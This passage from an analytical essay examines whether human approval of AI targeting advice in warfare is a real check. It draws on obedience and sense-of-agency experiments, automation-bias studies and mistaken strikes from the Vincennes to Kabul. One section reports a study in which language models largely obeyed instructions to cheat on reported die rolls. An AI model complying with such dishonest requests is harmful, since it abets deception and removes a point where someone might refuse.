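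It also matters what kind of authority people were obeying. Milgram thought the experimenter's power came from being in charge, while several critics thought it came from seeming to know about electric shocks. Blass showed students a film of an obedient teacher and asked them to rank six explanations. Expertise came first and the right to give orders a very close second, with no significant difference between them. (These students were judging someone else's behaviour 30 years later, so this is weak evidence about the teacher's own motives.)

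Military staff defer to both rank and expertise. A lawyer in the approval chain, for example, accepts the commander's rank and the analyst's knowledge. An electrical engineer who took part in Milgram's obedience experiments stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks did no permanent damage, he replied that he had received shocks himself and knew what they did. An officer with no independent information about a target can't challenge an analyst in that way.

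People may also obey when nobody has given an order. *Obedience without orders* (2025) argues that a participant who continues without direct commands can still be responding to the implicit demands of the system. This account may fit an approval chain better than Milgram's standard experiment does, because an official doesn't need an order to sign a file if the deadline and earlier signatures already show what everyone expects.

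### Problems with Milgram's data

Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted replies, so some volunteers faced more pressure than the published method suggests. Many also seem to have doubted the set-up. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, volunteers in his first experiment believed the shocks were real, but his notes suggest that some later versions were hard to take seriously. Volunteers who went to 450 volts while suspecting a trick provide little evidence about willingness to hurt anyone.

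The famous 65% obedience rate is also one result among many. Across the 21 pooled versions, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) continued to the maximum shock, so most people refused at some point. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and Milgram designed many of them as he went along. When Haslam and colleagues analysed the versions together, they did not find support for the well-known conclusion that Yale's prestige made people more obedient.

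Some critics think the teachers in Milgram's experiments trusted the scientist not to let anyone be seriously harmed. If so, Milgram learned less about cruelty than he believed, but his experiments may be more relevant to military targeting, where a reviewer can make the same kind of mistake by assuming that someone competent has already checked the building.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Obedience rates measure what people did and are weak evidence of how responsible they felt. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied the feeling of responsibility more directly, in experiments where volunteers give each other real but mild electric shocks for small payments. Everyone consents, and the researchers set the shocks to each person's pain threshold.

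Caspar asks people how responsible they feel, but many may give the answer that makes them look good, so she also uses a less obvious measure. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the delay as shorter if they moved voluntarily than if a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger. Psychologists call this intentional binding and use the judged delay as a rough measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its effects.

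In a typical trial, the participant presses either a "shock" or a "no shock" key, and a tone sounds 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. The participant then estimates the delay. After dozens of trials, the researchers compare the participant's average estimate when choosing freely with their average estimate when following orders. A longer estimate under orders suggests a weaker sense of agency.

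### Giving orders and receiving them

Orders could move the sense of agency from the person who obeys to the person in command. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this with women in groups of three. Each took a turn as the commander, the agent who pressed the key, and the victim. The first experiment had usable data from 35 participants.

Agents judged the delay to be 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when a commander told them what to do. Following orders had apparently reduced the agents' sense of agency, but giving them had not increased the commanders'. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477) or merely watched the agent choose (475), and both were longer than the estimates of agents who made the choice and pressed the key themselves.

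People's own ratings differed from the time measure. Commanders put their responsibility at about 82%, close to the 89% of agents who chose freely, while agents under orders put theirs at 41%. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. The time measure may also have missed something, because the commanders were judging the delay after someone else's keypress.

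In a second experiment, with 31 usable participants, commanders had their own key. Agents again had a weaker sense of agency under orders, with average estimates of 413 milliseconds compared with 372. Commanders' estimates still did not differ significantly between trials where the agent had to obey and those where the agent could refuse.

In the first experiment, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (about 32 against 29 out of 60). In the second, they gave more as free agents (36 against 31), a reversal nobody had predicted. Victims in the second experiment could not tell whether the commander or the agent had decided on a shock, and Caspar and colleagues suggest that free agents gave more because victims might think the commander had decided. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it deserves a proper test, because victims of a military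 strike usually cannot tell who decided on it either.

### Cadets, officers and privates

*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students, all men. The civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders, as in the earlier work. The cadets showed no such drop, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. The results were the same whether a captain in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

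The researchers attribute the cadets' result to military life, but the cadets had just begun their training. They were also about three years younger than the students. Personality questionnaires did not explain the gap, but some other difference between young men who join an academy and those who don't might explain it.

A second experiment compared 28 new cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates with a similar length of service. The new cadets and the privates again showed no difference in their sense of agency between free choice and orders. The senior cadets, like civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they were free to choose. Caspar and colleagues think officer training may have restored this stronger sense of agency, since officers learn that they will have to answer for their own decisions and their subordinates' actions.

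On the time measure, the senior cadets had no significant advantage over the others when following orders. A measure of brain activity was more encouraging. The senior cadets' brains responded strongly to the tone whether or not they had chosen the action, while the privates' responses were weak in both cases. But the senior cadets also had university degrees, which the privates were not required to have. To find out whether training made the difference, researchers would have to follow the same people through it.

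Orders usually reduce people's sense of agency, but not always. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) found that volunteers inside a brain scanner kept their sense of agency under orders, unlike people who did the same task outside it.

### People in the middle, and a robot

The 2022 experiments most closely resemble a chain of command. The participant either decided whether the victim should get a shock or passed on the experimenter's decision. A human then pressed the key, except in some trials where the participant was in command and a simple robot pressed it.

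Caspar and colleagues found no difference in sense of agency between people who commanded a human, people who commanded a robot and people who passed on an order. Only 28 of the 48 participants in the version with the time measure gave usable estimates. Nobody in this experiment both chose and pressed the shock key, so the sense of agency may have been equally low or equally high in all three positions.

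Participants rated their responsibility at 56% when they passed on an order, 76% when they commanded a human and 86% when they commanded the robot. A related brain-scan experiment with 40 volunteers also found lower ratings for passing on orders, but its comparison between commanding the robot and commanding a human was inconclusive.

The robot result is a little surprising, because Güneysu expected people who operate autonomous weapons to feel less responsible for the outcome. But this robot only pressed the button it was told to press, so a commander could hardly claim that the robot had chosen the victim. Commanders might feel less responsible if a weapon selected its own targets.

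Participants who felt more responsible also ordered fewer shocks when they were in command (a correlation of −0.39). This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that feeling responsible affects behaviour. However, the behaviour could instead affect the feeling, since someone who has just ordered 50 shocks has a reason to play down their responsibility.

### The 2025 comparison

Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, scanned military and civilian volunteers who acted both as agents and as commanders. Following orders weakened the sense of agency in both roles. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no differences between the military and civilian groups.

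They took this as a sign that everyday surroundings have little influence, which fits poorly with the 2020 results. But the study included only 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to the BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025), a press release from the study's funder. Groups that small would probably reveal only a large difference. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, added that people in lower ranks might respond differently from officer cadets.

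A summary of the wider project, *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*, mentions a second experiment in which participants could disobey. Military participants had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed. If that result holds up, a soldier who refuses an unlawful order may have little sense that the refusal was their own doing.

### What this means for an approval chain

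The most consistent finding is that people who carried out orders or passed them on rated themselves less responsible than people who made the decision. This supports the claim that a chain of command makes its members feel less responsible.

The time measure is harder to interpret. The psychologist Marc Buehner found in 2012 that people also judge a delay as shorter when they watch a machine press the button. The effect may therefore come partly from seeing that one event caused another, not only from feeling responsible for the action oneself. That would help explain why the time measure and the ratings give different results for commanders and intermediaries.

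Even if we could measure exactly how responsible people feel, we could not infer from that who deserves blame. Someone might feel little responsibility because they care little about the victim, which would normally make us blame them more.

Caspar's experiments also leave out most of what goes wrong in a mistaken strike. The shocks were mild, the victims had agreed to them, and in most of the experiments participants took their own turn as victim. Everyone knew exactly what the "shock" key would do and had no facts to check. The officials in the bakery case failed to check an old photograph and did not knowingly choose to hurt a baker. Caspar's results matter for such cases only if people who feel less responsible also check less carefully.

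Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 60% of bad targets and misses 40%. If three reviewers are equally careful and their misses are unrelated, only about 6% of bad targets get past all of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If each relaxes because the others are there and catches only 25%, about 42% get through (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), slightly more than with one careful reviewer. The reviewers' misses would often be related because they all rely on the same target folder, so extra reviewers could help even less.

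An experiment could test whether this happens. Researchers would give serving officers, enlisted analysts and civilian officials realistic target folders, some with a planted error such as an out-of-date photograph. They would randomly assign each person to review a folder either alone or after three colleagues had apparently signed it. Some reviewers would sign for the whole folder. Others would sign for one specific fact, such as the date of the latest image, knowing that an investigator might question them about it.

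Researchers would mainly measure how often reviewers asked for a new photograph or stopped the strike. They would also record how responsible the reviewers felt, to see whether this explained any drop in checking. They could compare Milgram's explanation with Haslam and Reicher's by measuring commitment to the mission and varying whether a superior was present. To test officer training, they would have to randomly assign some people to extra accountability training and examine them before and after.

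Such a study would need far more people than Caspar's. If lone reviewers caught 60% of the errors and reviewers who saw earlier signatures caught 45%, researchers would need about 170 people in each group, each reviewing one folder, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A further group could see a software recommendation instead of signatures, which would show whether people become as much less careful after a machine's approval as after their colleagues'.

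## Whether human approval of AI advice is a real check

Human approval is a real check on AI targeting advice only if the person approving would notice a wrong recommendation and could stop the strike. Armed forces often respond to worries about AI in targeting by pointing out that a human approves every strike. If that person is unlikely to notice errors or can't act on them, the approval does little more than record who signed off and can be blamed.

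*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias: acting on wrong advice (an error of commission) and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The second may have happened in Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. People can also distrust a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who rejected every target would catch every error but would be useless because they would also reject all the good advice, so a fair test has to count good advice rejected as well as bad advice accepted.

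### West Point cadets identify aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took a test in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and the cadets could keep their own or switch. Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also made some of the advice wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

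In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials where the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them.

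Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the number of trials suggests that they included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds. The public scored 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the groups may differ in other ways.

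The test was also easier for reviewers than most targeting work is. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user may see the yellow box first. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission. They also did not count cases where the machine repeated a mistake the participant had already made, because the participant did not switch answers. An analyst would be in that position if the folder and the software carried the same outdated label.

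### Decisions with no correct answer

AI advice may have more influence when a reviewer can't look up the answer. A reviewer can look up whether an aircraft has a tapered wing, but not how many civilian deaths a military advantage is worth. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino, Emilie Caspar and two colleagues asked cadets to play drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack after seeing how many enemies were present and what else the attack might destroy. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a cautious AI.

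The AI's advice swayed the cadets in the morally difficult scenarios, and they rated themselves less responsible when they worked with either AI. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in a follow-up with 36 Belgian cadets and officers, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 75 when they decided alone and 69 with AI support. The drop is statistically reliable but small, and participants still felt largely responsible when they had AI support.

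In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave advisers much longer to win people's trust. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a person. The cadets then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people, to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million.

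Each cadet chose once alone, again after the assistant advised minimising total deaths, and a third time after the assistant advised minimising civilian deaths. The first piece of advice changed the answers of 30 cadets (48%). Of those 30, 28 changed their answer again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original choice. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", but the first piece of advice changed about the same share of answers when it came from a robot (20 of 41) as when it came from a human (10 of 21).

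The half of the cadets who changed their minds may have been thinking carefully about a new argument rather than lacking firm views, and no comparison group answered three times without advice. The second change of mind is more worrying for an approval chain. If people tend to move towards whatever they heard last, a reviewer who sees a single recommendation will tend to move towards it. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting the competing considerations together.

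The 48% in this study and the 4% at West Point measure different things. Tossell and colleagues counted people who changed their minds at all on one hard moral question, while Kahn and colleagues counted switches to a plainly wrong answer. An Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, reports experiments in which image-recognition AI made no significant difference to decisions about whether to shoot, at least in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. Together, these results suggest that advice influences people most when they cannot check it.

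### Whether more time helps

In an early experiment on time pressure, people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Salatino and colleagues likewise expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI. Participants in their study felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15 (71 versus 73), but the only reported influence on how often they attacked was the type of scenario. They attacked in 96% of the clear cases for attacking, 2% of the clear cases against and 60% of the morally difficult ones.

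*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a similar drone task, tested the question more directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers followed more bad recommendations when they had AI support, but time pressure did not make this worse.

One explanation is that extra seconds help only if people can do something with them. In the drone tasks, participants could reread the scenario but could not order another photograph or telephone someone who knew the area. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about the difference between ten seconds and ten minutes, which is long enough to consult a second source.

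### Asking a machine to cheat

By the time someone approves an AI's advice, somebody has already told the software what to aim for, and a vague goal can let people ask for something they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* puts the number of participants at more than 8,000.

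In the main task, participants rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

| How participants instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
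| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who uses a machine to cheat by writing it a rule has to state the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die shows a two, whereas someone who only turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. A commander who asks targeting software for more targets per day might similarly avoid thinking about which errors will produce them, though nobody has tested that.

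Köbis and colleagues also gave people and language models written instructions. When told to cheat on every roll, about half the people reported honestly, even though they had a financial incentive to comply. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating, and newer models may behave differently. But replacing a junior analyst with software can remove someone who might have refused. When people had to put the request into words, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a person, so the vagueness of the dial seems to have mattered more than whether the request went to a machine.

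In a related experiment for *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the task much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve it, which suggests some used it to ease their consciences.

The participants in both experiments knew they were being selfish, but an officer who approves a wrong target usually believes it is the right one. The results are therefore better evidence about people who set a system's goals than about people who review its output.

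### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot missiles

Air-defence crews had to decide whether to trust a computer's label long before Maven existed. The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In 2003 it classified objects on its radar using programmed rules, and a crew could then fire based on that classification.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's display wrongly showed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired and killed both airmen aboard the jet.

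The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how little information the Patriot crew had. Programmers had based the system's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles on models from around the world, so the rules were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, and the Patriot battery had not loaded a second set of codes that might have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course, but the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

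Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in an F/A-18 near Karbala. More people were involved this time, but they all made the same mistake. One battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also misidentified it. A second battery then detected the jet and took it for a missile too. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

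US Patriot units fired on 11 objects in that campaign, and two were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) found in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem. Developers had not fully fixed it, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

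The software's mistakes were also rare enough to be hard to anticipate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and only nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to engage. If the software mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,500, it would produce about as many false alarms as real ones. A crew that correctly believed the system hardly ever misread an aircraft could therefore still be wrong to assume that an alarm was almost certainly real. The board recommended giving operators more control.

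More human control does not guarantee a better decision. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* overrode a correct identification in 1988. In the Patriot cases, though, the crews needed reasons to doubt the display, and their training and equipment gave them very few.

Nobody was punished for either shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado, and that no one was charged or disciplined. Central Command also decided against disciplinary action over the F/A-18, although the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* mentions a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. White's father did not want the soldiers punished. Hawley also warned against blaming the operators too much, and traced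 their errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

### Lavender

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had a minute to judge one object, Israeli analysts in Gaza reportedly had to judge thousands of people. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said commanders had set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. In the first weeks of the war the limit was reportedly 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and commanders sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior one.

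The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described the software as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence, and said they must examine each target independently. It also said its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm in each strike.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, whoever chose that level is more responsible for a wrong name than a hurried analyst is. The same is true of the limits on civilian deaths, if the officers described them accurately. An analyst who confirms that a strike falls within the limit has checked that it complies with a commander's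 earlier decision, but hasn't judged whether killing this particular person justifies 15 civilian deaths.

### How long each target gets

The average time available to review a target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of targets. If 12 reviewers each work ten hours on a list of 600 targets, each target gets an average of 12 minutes of review. If every target needs three signatures, each signer has an average of four minutes, so requiring more signatures without adding staff makes each review shorter.

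The same calculation shows why the disputed review time for Lavender matters. At 20 seconds a name, 20 reviewers working ten hours a day could get through 37,000 names in about a day. At 20 minutes a name, they would need about two months. The pace reported for the opening of the Iran campaign also raises the question of whether human approval was a real check.

Time also matters less if everyone spends it on the same record. Take the careful reviewers from the earlier example, who each caught 60% of bad targets, and suppose that they need a good separate source, such as a new photograph, to do so. Only one error in five leaves any trace in the target folder, and a reviewer who reads the folder catches 60% of those. The chance that at least one reviewer catches a given error is then:

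| Number of reviewers | Each uses a different source | All read the same folder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12% |
| 3 | 94% | 19% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 20% |

No number of people reading the folder can catch more than 20% of the errors, because the other 80% are invisible to all of them. One person with a new photograph does three times as well as ten people rereading the old one. The figures are invented, and separate sources are rarely as independent as they are in the middle column. Even so, three more signatures would have added very little in the bakery case.

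### When approval is a check

A reviewer needs enough time to check evidence beyond the recommendation itself. The experiments discussed here don't establish how long that takes, and it must depend on the target. But a command can at least work out how long its staff need to obtain and read a recent image. If it gives them less time than that, they cannot check whether the recommendation relies on an out-of-date image before they approve it.

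The evidence is strongest that human approval works as a check when the person has independent information. The West Point cadets did well when they could compare the aircraft with a guide and had already given their own answer. The Patriot crews had nothing comparable, and the three stations that misidentified the F/A-18 only reinforced one another's error. An analyst who checks Maven's suggestion against the database it came from is in much the same position as those crews.

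Reviewers must also be free to refuse. Formally they usually are, but an officer who must prove the machine wrong before stopping a strike, or who is reprimanded for delaying target approvals, will probably refuse less often. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior leaders rather than the operator's bias. A command could test how free its reviewers are by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many they reject.

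Refusing approval is not always safer. If the object approaching the Patriot battery had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. But a planned strike on a building can usually wait for a new photograph.

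## Who was held to account in earlier cases

No one faced punishment for the two Patriot shootdowns, but other mistaken attacks have ended differently. Six are well documented: four by US forces, one by the Netherlands and one by Israel. Investigators did not trace any of them to modern AI, so they give an idea of how armed forces handle such mistakes when software is not the main suspected cause.

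### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that airliners shared with military jets. About seven minutes after the ship detected the plane, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A sailor checking identification signals had picked up a military code, perhaps from another aircraft on the ground, and announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter. Another sailor kept calling out that it was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this report on to Rogers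 without checking his own display. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, someone had also looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark and the flight was late.

Crootof treats the case as an example of automation bias, because the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner with a fighter's icon. But the investigators traced that label to a person, and the sensor data Aegis recorded were accurate. The crew may have trusted the icon once it appeared, but they ignored the system's correct altitude data.

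General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought Rogers had made the correct decision given the facts he had. He issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, whose last report he thought "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error had been decisive and argued that such letters were meant to be private, which was impossible after so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. Crowe concluded that the shootdown was "not the result of culpable conduct" aboard the ship and that Iran bore the main responsibility. No officer or sailor faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

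Crowe was not an ideal reviewer. He had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Crowe's errors don't prove bad faith, because the ship's own first report had also got the altitude wrong.

### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

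On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot decided to fire without asking anyone above him. He was supposed to report unknown aircraft to a senior officer aboard an AWACS, the radar plane directing flights in the area, and that officer could have stopped the attack. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, the lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. The pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots.

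An Air Force board blamed the 1994 friendly fire shootdown of Black Hawk helicopters on a "chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that one official counted more than 130 separate mistakes. According to an encyclopedia entry, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the officer directing the AWACS controllers said "No one is responsible" when asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters.

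That officer was the only person the Air Force tried, and the court-martial acquitted him. Investigators had looked at 14 officers, and the Air Force had initially charged six, including the wingman, whom it accused of negligent homicide. Ten of the 14 received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. The general in charge of the task force received an admonition and moved to a post without a command. Sixteen months after the shootdown, and six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff also barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

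The best-known explanation is in Snook's *Friendly Fire*. Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, argues that no culprit emerged because there was none. He describes "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from what the written procedures require. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, usually for sensible reasons. This causes trouble when units that rarely deal with each other suddenly have to, and each assumes that the others still follow the rules as written.

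The helicopter flights are a good example of this. The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but officials had made an exception for the Black Hawks' frequent trips to one town, and the fighter pilots did not know about it. Helicopter crews also routinely used an identification code meant for use outside the zone and told GAO that nobody had corrected them.

But the conclusion that there was "no culprit" is too generous. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an AWACS order to break off from an Iraqi aircraft, and the director of operations then reminded pilots of their duty to report. The task force commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff but was told none could be spared. Snook's theory explains why breaking a rule can feel normal to the people doing it, but it is a weaker excuse for superiors who have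 already noticed the drift and can stop it.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 a US special forces commander in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called on an AC-130 gunship to attack a building held by the Taliban. The crew fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital about 400 metres away, which roughly matched the description they had. The charity counted 42 dead.

The hospital had given its coordinates to US officials, who had entered them correctly in the no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list during the flight. In Minab, too, the correct information existed, but the people who needed it did not see it. Hospital staff began alerting US officials about 11 minutes after the first shots. The message took roughly another 19 minutes to pass through several headquarters and stop the firing, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

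Generals from outside Afghanistan investigated and found human error made worse by faulty equipment and procedures. They concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. The US commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He did not call it a war crime, a term CENTCOM (2016) said is typically reserved for intentional acts.

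Sixteen people received administrative penalties for the attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital, including a general, members of the gunship's crew and special forces soldiers (Anchorage Daily News, 2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) listed one suspension from command, seven reprimands, six referrals to counselling and two to retraining. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the general was the officer suspended from command, but CENTCOM's account does not say this and seems to describe them as two different people.

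Doctors Without Borders called the penalties "out of proportion" to the destruction, according to BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing*. Courthouse News reported that John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed need for a deliberate act "flatly wrong". The military made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

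### Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding area. The Dutch government estimates that at least 70 civilians died, while the peace organisation PAX estimates at least 85.

The Netherlands belonged to a US-led coalition. American and other allied officers chose and developed the targets, and a Dutch officer known as the red card holder could refuse them on behalf of the Netherlands. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the factory, could not check what the Americans told them, and had no military lawyer to advise the red card holder. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reported that the Dutch went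 ahead after the US advised them that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. With only US information to go on, the red card holder had little basis for refusing the strike.

In 2020 the government appointed a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, which reported in January 2025. According to PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager*, the commission concluded that the Netherlands could and should have known that people, many of them displaced, lived around the factory. It also found that Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister at the time, had misinformed parliament. For example, she had told members that the pilot could have called off the attack, although the pilot had no say.

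The commission also criticized the commander of the Dutch detachment, who had ticked "no" on a form that asked about suspected civilian casualties. A separate inquiry into his conduct cleared him in December 2025, and a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Defensie's *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (2026), gives its reasons. He had telephoned the ministry within hours to warn that civilians might have died. He left this off the form because on all such forms the detachment recorded only what someone had observed.

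Nobody lost a job or faced a charge over Hawija. The minister in office in 2025 apologised, and he repeated the apology in person in the town in January 2026. The Netherlands had already paid about €4 million for projects in the region and planned further projects worth about €10 million, according to PAX. But the ministry still refuses to compensate individual victims, as De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reported in June.

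### Kabul, 2021, and Gaza, 2024

On 29 August 2021, days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US strike team followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. The team's commander approved a drone strike on what he believed was another bomber. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. Analysts had apparently mistaken the water containers he loaded for explosives.

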